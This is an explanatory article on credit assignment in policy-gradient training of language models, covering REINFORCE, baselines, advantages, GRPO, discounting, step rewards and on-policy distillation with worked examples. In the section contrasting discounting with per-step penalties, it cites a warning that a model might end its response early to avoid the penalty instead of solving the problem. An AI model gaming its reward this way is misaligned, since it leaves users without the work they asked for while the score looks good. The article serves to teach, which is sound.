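# Credit assignment in policy gradients: step rewards and terminal outcome rewards

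## How a policy gradient learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number (the reward), and training adjusts the system so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. Policy gradient methods do this by directly adjusting the *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. They make each sampled action more or less likely in proportion to a number assigned to that action. When the system is a language model, the policy is the model itself. Each action's number can come from one reward at the end of the attempt or from separate rewards along the way, and the choice affects how quickly the model learns and what it learns to do.

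### States, actions and steps

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and samples every token from a probability distribution that depends on the text before it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this field, describes the process in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. While the model writes a single answer, the next state is always the current text plus the new token. For an agent that browses websites or runs code over many turns, Zhang treats the whole response in a turn as one action, and the next state also depends on what the website or program sends back.

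A *trajectory*, written $\tau$, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or the end of the episode. A *step* is the unit within a trajectory to which a trainer can attach a reward, such as a line of reasoning, a tactic in a formal proof, or an agent's turn. A step usually holds many tokens. Its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the formulas below hold whether $a_t$ stands for a token or a step. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory.

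Trajectories can be long. According to Zhang, a solution to a grade-school arithmetic problem takes around 500 tokens, while a solution to a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents run for 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

An *outcome reward* is a single reward at the end of the trajectory, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A *process reward*, or step reward, goes to an individual step. Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, likens training on outcomes alone to teaching a fifth grader mathematics with a machine that marks the answer in the blank and never looks at the working. A teacher who marked every line of the working would be handing out process rewards. In both cases the total reward of a trajectory is $R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t$; under an outcome reward every $r_t$ except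 the last is zero. (Many textbooks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The formulas here leave it out.)

### The REINFORCE gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the model assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. Training aims to maximize the expected reward, the average over all the trajectories the model might produce:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

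The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest. It looks hard to compute, because the reward comes from outside the model, perhaps from a program that compares the answer with a key, and such a program has no derivative with respect to $\theta$. But $\theta$ enters the sum only through the probabilities $P_\theta(\tau)$. The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, which gives the log-derivative identity $\nabla_\theta P_\theta = P_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$. Substituting it turns the gradient back into an average:

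$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they vanish. What remains is

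$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;R(\tau)\Big].$$

A trainer can estimate this by averaging over a batch of sampled trajectories. The derivation follows *Part 3* of OpenAI's introductory course. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) named the method REINFORCE and proved that its average update is proportional to the true gradient when all parameters share a learning rate. The proof also covers episodes with a single reward at the end.

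Each term in the sum is a vector multiplied by a weight. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, which statisticians call the score, points in the direction that makes the sampled action more probable in that state. A positive weight moves the parameters in that direction, a negative weight moves them in the opposite direction, and a larger weight of either sign moves them further. Since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, raising the probability of one action lowers the total probability of the others. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with nothing subtracted, the update reinforces every token of a correct answer, and incorrect answers contribute nothing to it.

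Programmers usually give an optimizer a "loss", the negative of each action's log-probability times its weight. OpenAI cautions against using this loss to measure progress. Its gradient matches the policy gradient only at the current parameters and on freshly sampled data, and the loss can fall without limit while the policy gets worse.

### Reward-to-go and baselines

The total reward is a crude weight, and trainers can replace it with better ones without changing the expected gradient. The reason is a short lemma. In any state, the score averages to zero over the policy's own choices:

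$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The simplest unit that Williams analyzed is a policy with two possible actions and a single parameter, which sets the probability $p$ of the first action through the logistic function. The score is $1-p$ for the first action and $-p$ for the second, so the average score is $p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0$.

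Now consider a reward that arrived before the action $a_t$. By the time the model reaches $s_t$ that reward is a fixed number, whatever the model does next. It multiplies a score that averages to zero, so the product averages to zero as well, and the trainer can drop it. Rewards that come after the action do not drop out this way. OpenAI's *Extra Material* explains the difference with a person who chooses each morning, with equal odds, between a jog and an early start at work. Knowing what happened yesterday leaves the odds at 50-50. Knowing that the person arrived at work early settles the matter: there was no jog. A later reward carries information about the action in just this manner, and the averaging argument fails for it. The weight that survives is the *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end:

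$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{H} r_{t'}.$$

Williams had already noted in 1992 that when rewards arrive at every time step, summing them all works, but treating the episode as many overlapping ones might assign credit better. Williams did not give the details.

The same lemma permits a *baseline*, a quantity $b(s_t)$ that may depend on the state but not on the action. Its contribution to the expected gradient is $b(s_t)$ times zero, so subtracting it leaves the average unchanged, though it can change individual samples a great deal. Suppose the earlier two-action policy has $p=0.5$, and the first action earns 101 and the second 100. Without a baseline, a sample of the first action contributes $0.5\times101=50.5$ to the gradient and a sample of the second contributes $-0.5\times100=-50$. The true gradient is their average, 0.25, which would take a very large number of samples to detect. With a baseline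 of 100.5, the first action contributes $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and the second $-0.5\times(-0.5)=0.25$, so every sample equals the true gradient. Real problems are never this neat, but a baseline works the same way in them, by weighting each sample by how far its reward is above or below the baseline instead of by the reward's size.

The theorem holds for any such baseline and doesn't specify which to use, as Williams acknowledged. The evidence for adaptive baselines, which track the policy's recent rewards, came from experiments in which they sped up learning considerably.

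### Value, action value and advantage

The usual reference level is the reward the policy can expect from where it stands. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the standard definitions. The *value* of a state is the expected reward-to-go when the policy continues from it, and the *action value* is the expected reward-to-go when the policy takes a particular action there and then continues as usual:

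$$V^\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_t\mid s_t\big],\qquad Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_t\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The *advantage* is the action value minus the value, or $Q^\pi-V^\pi$ for short,

$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_t\mid s_t,a_t\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_t\mid s_t\big],$$

that is, how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, these quantities have a plain meaning. $V$ is the probability that the model, continuing from the text so far, ends with a correct answer, and $A$ is the amount by which choosing this token or step shifts that probability.

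Both $Q$ and $A$ are legitimate weights. Replacing the reward-to-go with its average $Q$ leaves the expected gradient alone, and going from $Q$ to $A$ only subtracts the baseline $V$. The policy gradient then reads

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Schulman and colleagues point out that this choice comes close to the lowest possible variance, or scatter between samples. It also has the right sign, because the update raises the probability of an action exactly when the action is better than average. But $A$ is unknown, so a trainer has to estimate it, either with a second network that learns to predict $V$ or from *rollouts*, which are continuations sampled from the policy at the point in question. Errors in the estimate can bias the gradient, and more data does not remove bias as it reduces noise.

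### The credit assignment problem

The *credit assignment problem* is to estimate how much each action contributed to the final result. Minsky (1961) posed it in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* for programs that play chess or checkers or write other programs. These tasks have a clear criterion of success, but each success or failure follows from a vast number of internal decisions. If the run succeeds, Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

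One way to assign credit is to divide it equally, so that each decision in a task with a million decisions receives a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this works only in special cases where the decisions are sufficiently independent, and the machines built that way were correspondingly weak at solving problems. One example was a program by Richard Friedberg that tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated a program at random, ran it, and used the success or failure to reinforce individual instructions. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg's work attributed this partly to changing one instruction at a time, which made the steps of the search too small. Minsky attributed it to credit assignment, because a working program depends on groups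 of instructions that function together, so it makes little sense to reward them individually.

As a remedy, Minsky proposed defining success "in some rich local sense", and the paper quotes Allen Newell, another founder of the field, making a similar point. Newell doubted that "win, lose, or draw" held enough information for a machine to learn chess in the time available, and wanted to reinforce the subgoals reached along the way. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already used a similar local signal. After each move, it compared its direct evaluation of the position with the evaluation it got by looking further ahead, and learned from the difference without waiting for the game to end.

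Newell's doubt has not held up as a general rule. As Feng notes, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reached expert-level scores in mathematics and programming through training with rewards based on completed solutions. This is probably partly because a pretrained language model already produces some correct solutions for the update to reinforce, whereas Friedberg's program began from random instructions. Minsky had allowed for something similar, listing "advanced resources, given initially" as one alternative to a carefully graded course of training problems.

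Williams found the same problem in REINFORCE. The version with one reward per episode was especially slow in simulations, and Williams attributed this to its spreading credit or blame "uniformly over all past times". The expected gradient is still correct. Good actions appear more often in successful trajectories than in failed ones, and over enough samples this difference accumulates while the undeserved credit cancels out.

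### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of two algorithms that recur in work on language models, makes several updates from each batch of samples. It clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities to limit how far each batch can move the policy. PPO also trains a value network, often about as large as the policy, and uses its predictions of $V$ to compute a separate advantage for every token. Zhang describes this network as the weak point because it has to give reliable predictions at every position in texts thousands of tokens long.

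Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the clipping and discards the value network. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and uses the group itself as the reference level:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Answers that score above the group's average get a positive weight, and those below it get a negative one. If all the answers are right, or all wrong, their rewards contribute nothing to the update. The group mean is not strictly a baseline, because it includes the answer's own reward. That alone would only multiply the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. Neither operation distinguishes between parts of an answer. In the outcome-reward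 version of GRPO, every token of answer $i$ receives the same $\hat A_i$, whether it belongs to the line that solved the problem or to a mistake that a later line corrected.

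## The weight each action gets under a terminal reward and under step rewards

A small example can be used to compare giving every step of an answer the same weight with the alternatives. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in three steps. Before it starts, its chance of reaching the correct answer is 0.5. Step 1 is a good idea and raises the chance to 0.8. Step 2 contains a mistake and lowers it to 0.2. Step 3 doesn't repair the mistake, so the answer is wrong and the outcome reward is 0. The chances 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 are the values of the states in which the model writes steps 1, 2 and 3.

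### Three sets of weights for one failure

The simplest weight is the outcome minus a constant baseline of 0.5, the model's average reward on this problem. Every step gets $0-0.5=-0.5$, so the update penalizes the good first step as much as the mistake. GRPO does the same, except that it also divides by the standard deviation.

A trainer who knows the value of each state can subtract that instead, which makes the weights $-0.5$, $-0.8$ and $-0.2$. The mistake now gets the largest penalty, because the failure came from a position where the model usually succeeds, but step 1 still gets $-0.5$. Of the three weights, only the advantage, which is the change in the chance of success that each step caused, rewards step 1.

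| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Outcome minus 0.5 | Outcome minus value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, good idea | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2, mistake | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3, wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The advantages add up to $-0.5$, the outcome minus the starting chance. This always happens, because every intermediate chance enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus:

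$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} A_t = R - V(s_1).$$

*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats this total as a fixed budget of credit and describes GRPO as spreading it evenly over the tokens. This is literally true only if the trainer also divides each answer's update by its length, as *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did when it introduced GRPO. Without the division, each step receives the whole $-0.5$.

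### Why the weights agree on average

Both $-0.5$ and $+0.3$ can be correct weights for step 1 because $-0.5$ is its weight in this trajectory and $+0.3$ is its average weight over many attempts. If the model continued from the same first step many times, 80% of the attempts would succeed and give the step a weight of $+0.5$, and 20% would fail and give it $-0.5$. The average is $0.8\times0.5-0.2\times0.5=+0.3$, which is the advantage.

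After the mistake at step 2, the model still succeeds 20% of the time, so with the constant baseline the mistake gets an average weight of $0.2\times0.5-0.8\times0.5=-0.3$, while its advantage is $-0.6$. The difference of 0.3 is the value of the state before the mistake minus the baseline, $0.8-0.5$. It is the same for anything the model could have written at that step, so it drops out of the expected gradient, as any baseline does.

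A numerical check is easy. Say that in this state the model makes the mistake with probability 0.25 and otherwise writes a sound step that guarantees success, which gives the required value of $0.25\times0.2+0.75\times1=0.8$. For a single logistic parameter that makes the mistake more likely, the scores are $0.75$ for the mistake and $-0.25$ for the sound step. The expected gradient with the constant baseline is

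$$0.25\times0.75\times(-0.3)+0.75\times(-0.25)\times0.5=-0.15,$$

and with the advantages it is

$$0.25\times0.75\times(-0.6)+0.75\times(-0.25)\times0.2=-0.15.$$

Both push the parameter towards fewer mistakes by the same amount. Subtracting the state's value from the outcome also gives $-0.15$, because the resulting weights average to the advantages.

Schulman and colleagues prove that a weight leaves the expected gradient correct if it is an unbiased estimate of the action value, minus any quantity that was fixed before the action. The weights in all three columns of the table meet this condition if the values are exact.

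The proviso matters much more for the last column than for the others. Suppose a value network wrongly predicts 0.4 after step 1 instead of 0.8. If the weight is the outcome minus the value, step 2 gets $-0.4$ instead of $-0.8$, but the same shift applies to every alternative to step 2, so the average gradient doesn't change. If the weight is the difference between successive values, step 1 gets $0.4-0.5=-0.1$ in every trajectory that contains it, so the model learns to avoid a good step.

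Generalized advantage estimation, introduced by Schulman and colleagues, lets the trainer choose a compromise between the last two columns of the table. The advantages from a step to the end add up to the outcome minus the value at that step (from step 2 on, $-0.6-0.2=-0.8$). The estimator takes this sum but multiplies each later term by a further factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ it gives each step's own advantage, the last column, and at $\lambda=1$ it gives the outcome minus the value, the column before it. At $\lambda=0.5$ the three steps get $-0.05$, $-0.7$ and $-0.2$.

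For an agent, the difference between successive values also includes luck, because a website or program may respond well or badly to the same action. If the values are exact, this difference plus any reward for the step equals the advantage on average, which is enough for an unbiased gradient estimate. Many methods estimate the values from outcomes.

### Correctness rewards for each step

A grader could instead mark each step 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The steps in the example then get rewards of 1, 0, 0. Summing the rewards from each step to the end gives rewards-to-go of 1, 0, 0 as well. Step 1 gets a positive weight, as it did with the advantage, so these marks might seem like a substitute that is easier to obtain.

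These step rewards change the objective, so the policy is now trained to maximize the expected number of correct steps. The trajectory now earns 1 in total even though its answer is wrong. A ten-step answer with nine correct steps and a wrong conclusion earns 9, while a correct three-step solution earns 3. Subtracting a baseline doesn't fix this, because baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged. The state values 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 also no longer apply, because the value of a state is now the expected number of correct steps still to come.

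Adding the outcome reward to the step rewards only partly helps. A correct three-step solution then has rewards-to-go of 4, 3 and 2, so earlier steps get more weight just because more steps follow them. Subtracting each state's value would remove this difference, but subtracting one average for the whole group, as GRPO does, would not.

Step rewards do not have to change the objective, however. Suppose the trainer uses the changes in the chance of success, $+0.3$, $-0.6$ and $-0.2$, as the step rewards and weights each action by the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. The weights are then $-0.5$, $-0.8$ and $-0.2$, the same as an outcome reward gives after subtracting the value of each state.

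### From steps to tokens

The training code updates the probabilities of tokens, so each reward needs a position in the token sequence. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes the convention for outcome rewards, in which the last token of a correct response gets 1 and all other tokens get 0. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends this to step rewards by putting each step's reward on the step's final token and zeros everywhere else. It can also add an outcome reward on the last token of the response. The code then sums the rewards backwards from the end. In *Stop Summation*'s own method, the rewards are transformed so that this sum behaves like a minimum.

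If the three steps of the example have 40, 60 and 20 tokens, the marks 1, 0, 0 go on the last token of each step, which are tokens 40, 100 and 120. Tokens 1 to 40 then have a reward-to-go of 1 and the rest have 0, so every token has the same reward-to-go as its step. If the first step's mark were on its first token instead, its other 39 tokens would have a reward-to-go of 0, because reward-to-go excludes earlier rewards.

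GRPO had a process version from the start. In 2024 Shao and colleagues used a process reward model, a trained model that scores each step, on every answer in the group. They pooled all the step scores into one set $\mathbf{R}$, normalized each score against the pool, and gave each token the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it:

$$\tilde r_i^{(j)}=\frac{r_i^{(j)}-\operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\operatorname{std}(\mathbf{R})},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{j:\ \mathrm{end}(j)\ge t}\tilde r_i^{(j)}.$$

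Here $r_i^{(j)}$ is the score of step $j$ in answer $i$, and $\mathrm{end}(j)$ is the position of that step's last token.

Suppose a group has two answers, the failed example with scores 1, 0, 0 and a correct solution with 1, 1, 1. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, so a score of 1 becomes $+0.71$ and a score of 0 becomes $-1.41$. Summing these values from each step to the end gives the correct solution's steps weights of $+2.12$, $+1.41$ and $+0.71$, and the failed answer's steps $-2.12$, $-2.83$ and $-1.41$. The good first step in the failed answer again gets a negative weight, despite its own positive score, because the sum includes the two bad steps after it. Some trainers avoid this by weighting each step by its own reward alone.

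The formula also affects answer length. It subtracts the mean once for every remaining step, and the number of remaining steps depends on what the model writes, so the subtraction is not a true baseline. Training therefore favors more steps when they score above the mean and fewer when they score below it.

### Discounting a terminal reward

All the weights so far count a reward in full however late it arrives. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks it once for every step in between, so that an outcome reward $R$ reaches step $t$ as

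$$G_t=\gamma^{H-t}R.$$

With a terminal reward and $\gamma=0.9$, the steps of a correct three-step solution get weights of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first step of a correct ten-step solution gets 0.39. If the answer is wrong, every step gets zero, regardless of the solution's length.

Schulman and colleagues used discounting to reduce noise. It removes most of the influence of rewards more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away, but adds a bias that remains even when the value network is perfect. The effect of a given $\gamma$ depends heavily on whether a step is a turn or a token. A factor of 0.99 per turn is mild for an agent that takes 20 turns, but applied per token to a 10,000-token answer, it would leave the first token with less than $10^{-43}$ of the reward. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, nearly all training frameworks for language models set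 $\gamma=1$.

Some researchers use discounting to assign credit. *Every Step Counts* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains models to query databases over several steps and uses $\gamma=0.98$ per step, on the grounds that late steps directly determine the outcome. This is a guess about each step's contribution based on its position. If a failure in the three-step example gave a reward of $-1$, discounting would put the largest share of the blame on step 3, even though step 2 did most of the damage.

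The other use is to shorten trajectories. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a search agent that averages 23 reasoning steps per task, the developers discount the outcome reward of correct trajectories. Of two correct trajectories, the shorter one then gives more reward to its opening actions. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this does to the objective. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its successful trajectories have average length $L$, then for $\gamma$ close to 1 its discounted reward is approximately

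$$J_\gamma\approx p\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big).$$

The leading term of the discounted objective is the accuracy $p$, and length enters only through the small factor $1-\gamma$. With finitely many policies to choose from, there is provably a threshold below 1 such that, for any $\gamma$ between it and 1, the best discounted policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successes.

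Below the threshold, training can favor a shorter solution that succeeds less often. In a version of their example, one policy always succeeds and takes three or four steps with equal probability, while another takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time. The first policy has the higher expected discounted reward when $\gamma=0.95$ (0.88 versus 0.86), but the second has the higher one when $\gamma=0.9$ (0.81 versus 0.77).

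In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50 with "larger" or "smaller" as feedback. Lower discount factors moved it towards the optimum of about 5.6 turns, which requires binary search. They consider this use of discounting incompatible with GRPO, which has no separate return for each turn. But Ayoub and colleagues combined discounting with GRPO by discounting the correctness reward for a whole answer according to its number of reasoning tokens. Their models wrote much shorter answers to mathematics problems at the same accuracy.

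Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, had the opposite experience on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents carry out multi-turn tasks. They call the effect a length tax: at $\gamma=0.95$, one extra turn that changes nothing lowers the credit that earlier turns receive from later rewards by 5%. In more than 90% of the groups in which every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit. Changing $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 1 raised the task completion rate from 68.5% to 71.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 68.2% to 78.2% at 9 billion and from 65.1% to 78.7% at 35 billion. The 9-billion model trained with discounting spent 24 turns on hard tasks instead of 31, and solved 9.8% of them instead of 19.4%. At that length the result is not surprising, since the first of 31 turns sees only a fifth of the final reward. (Ma and colleagues also discounted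 rewards for partial progress, so this isn't a pure test of a terminal reward.)

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar failure within single answers. When the discount factor on the correctness reward was too low, performance fell and the model quickly abandoned approaches that didn't immediately seem to lead to a correct answer. A low factor worked well for the repetition penalty, because the repeated tokens are close to the penalty, so the trainers gave each type of reward its own factor.

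An alternative to discounting is to subtract a small penalty for every step. The two methods treat failures differently, although Ayoub and colleagues regard them as equivalent. Discounting leaves the reward for a failed attempt at zero whatever its length, while a step penalty gives a quick failure a higher total reward than a slow one. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the model might therefore end its response early to limit the penalty instead of solving the problem.

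### How finely rewards arrive and how finely credit is assigned

A single outcome reward can give different weights to the actions in a trajectory. In the three-step example, the advantages of $+0.3$, $-0.6$ and $-0.2$ all derive from one outcome reward. Sullivan and Koller, in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that under mild assumptions even GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to an objective with step rewards estimated from the sampled answers. Step rewards, in turn, do not produce step-level credit when a trainer adds them up and gives every token the total.

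Zhang makes a related distinction among the 69 papers in that survey. Of these, 56 change how a signal derived from the outcome is distributed over actions. The other 13 supply something similar, such as additional rewards, but don't estimate which action was responsible for the outcome.

Ma and colleagues separated the two by experiment. Each AppWorld task comes with executable checks, such as whether the wake-up alarm is set to the requested time. The researchers reran the checks after every turn and set that turn's reward to half the change in the fraction of checks passed. They kept these rewards fixed and varied the unit that gets its own weight. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

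| Rewards | Unit of credit | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | Trajectory | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Outcome and progress | Trajectory | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Outcome and progress | Turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Outcome and progress | Token | 63.2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |

Adding progress to the trajectory's total reward made little difference. Scores fell by a point at 4 billion parameters and rose by one or two points at the larger sizes, all within or close to the variation between runs. Crediting the same progress to the turn in which it happened raised scores by a further 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 points.

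The turn-level method adds a second term to the usual group-relative weight. This term is the reward-to-go from each turn minus the average reward-to-go over all turns in the group. In a worked example, an agent has to change one alarm and switch off two others. It reads the list, changes the time, switches off one alarm and wrongly declares that it has finished. Since another attempt in the group succeeded, all four turns get negative weights: $-0.69$, $-0.69$, $-0.85$ and $-1.02$. But each turn that passes a check gets 0.17 more than the turn after it, which is exactly the progress reward for passing that check, and the false declaration gets the lowest weight.

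The second term also contains the outcome reward, so it strengthens the outcome signal as well as refining the credit. The stronger signal probably doesn't explain the gain, because the token-level version contains the same term and did worse than plain GRPO at 4 billion parameters. That version spread each turn's progress reward evenly along the turn, so later tokens were credited with less of it, although nothing in the checks distinguished them from earlier ones.

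## What a step reward can measure

In the AppWorld experiments, executable checks measured how much of the task the agent had finished after every turn. A half-written solution to a mathematics problem has no such checks, so a trainer who wants to reward its steps must first decide what the scores should measure. Most step rewards for language models measure whether a step is correct, the chance of success after it, the change in that chance (the step's progress), or the step's agreement with a stronger model. The same step can score very differently on these measures.

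### Correctness

A correctness reward is the grader's mark of 1 or 0 from the three-step example. A step counts as correct if it is valid given the problem and the steps before it. In formal mathematics a proof checker can decide this, but a solution in ordinary language needs a reader to judge it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used human readers to build PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4.

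The readers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress towards the solution, and everything else is negative. The labels therefore measure usefulness as well as correctness, although Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions. For most of the dataset, the readers stopped at the first negative step. In the three-step example, they would mark the first step positive and the second negative, and leave the third unlabelled.

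Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to pick one of 1,860 sampled solutions to each test problem. The picks were correct 78.2% of the time, well above the rates for majority voting and for a reward model trained on outcomes. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that generated the solutions, so the result doesn't show that correctness labels make good weights for a policy gradient.

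### Chance of success

Human labels are expensive. If the final answer is easy to check, a trainer can instead take the text up to the end of a step, sample $N$ continuations from it, and reward the step with the share that end correctly:

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)=\frac{\text{number of correct continuations}}{N}.$$

This is an estimate of the action value. In the example, the three steps would get about 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

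*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used rollouts in this way to label steps automatically, and then trained a process reward model to predict the labels. It compared soft labels, which are the share of correct continuations, with hard labels, which are 1 if any of eight continuations is correct. It trained on the hard labels, which are much more lenient. After the mistake in the example, the model still succeeds 20% of the time, so at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability $1-0.8^8=0.83$, and the mistake would usually get a hard label of 1. The hard label therefore measures whether the model can still reach the correct answer more than whether the step was good.

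Training with PPO on these rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH dataset. Outcome rewards would have produced much of this gain. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that automatically labeled step rewards had so far improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

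### Progress

Setlur and colleagues argued that a step reward should measure the change in the chance of success. They call the policy that produces the rollouts the *prover* ($\mu$), because it can differ from the policy being trained. The progress that a step makes is its advantage under the prover, $A^\mu=Q^\mu-V^\mu$. If the prover is the policy itself, the advantages of the steps in the example are $+0.3$, $-0.6$ and $-0.2$. A trainer can estimate the advantage from rollouts before and after the step, or train a model to predict it. A change in the chance of success is harder to estimate than the chance itself. With 20 rollouts from each point, the number Setlur and colleagues used, the estimate for step 2 has a standard error of about 0.13. That error is small compared with a true value of $-0.6$, but it would hide the contribution of a step that raises the chance by 0.05.

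*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measures progress on a logarithmic scale. Its reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ ruins a solution that was sound until then, and the step's reward is $\log(1-h_t)$. The rewards for a whole answer add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that it is correct. If the model estimated $h_t$ as 0.05 for step 1 of the example and 0.9 for step 2, the rewards would be $-0.05$ and $-2.3$. No step's reward can exceed zero, so a good idea scores no better than an equally safe routine step.

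### Agreement with a teacher

In *on-policy distillation*, the policy (the student) writes an answer, and the trainer computes how probable each of its tokens would have been under a stronger model (the teacher). The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$r_t=\log\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if lower. Averaged over tokens sampled from the student, the reward equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The average is therefore never positive, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. Computing the reward takes one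 pass of the teacher over the text, without an answer key or rollouts.

The chances 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 don't determine this reward, so the example also needs the probabilities that the student and the teacher give each step. Suppose the student writes the good first step with probability 0.1 and the teacher with probability 0.3. The reward for step 1 is then $\log 3=+1.1$. The student makes the mistake in step 2 with probability 0.25, as in the earlier calculation, and the teacher with probability 0.01, so the reward is $\log 0.04=-3.2$. After this mistake, both models reach the wrong conclusion with probability 0.9, so the reward for step 3 is 0.

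| Step | Correctness | Chance of success | Progress | Agreement with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, good idea | 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| 2, mistake | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| 3, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

A wrong answer can receive a step reward near zero in practice. *On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines Lab, shows a small model's attempt at a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The model did the arithmetic but ignored the melting. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began the phrases leading it astray, while the wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text. The lab weights each token only by its own log-ratio and saw no improvement from adding credit from later tokens.

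*Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that most of these token rewards are close to zero, with a long tail of strongly negative ones. A few tokens can therefore dominate an update. The teacher also scores text that it might never have written itself, so *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers must check whether the reward is reliable on the student's own trajectories.

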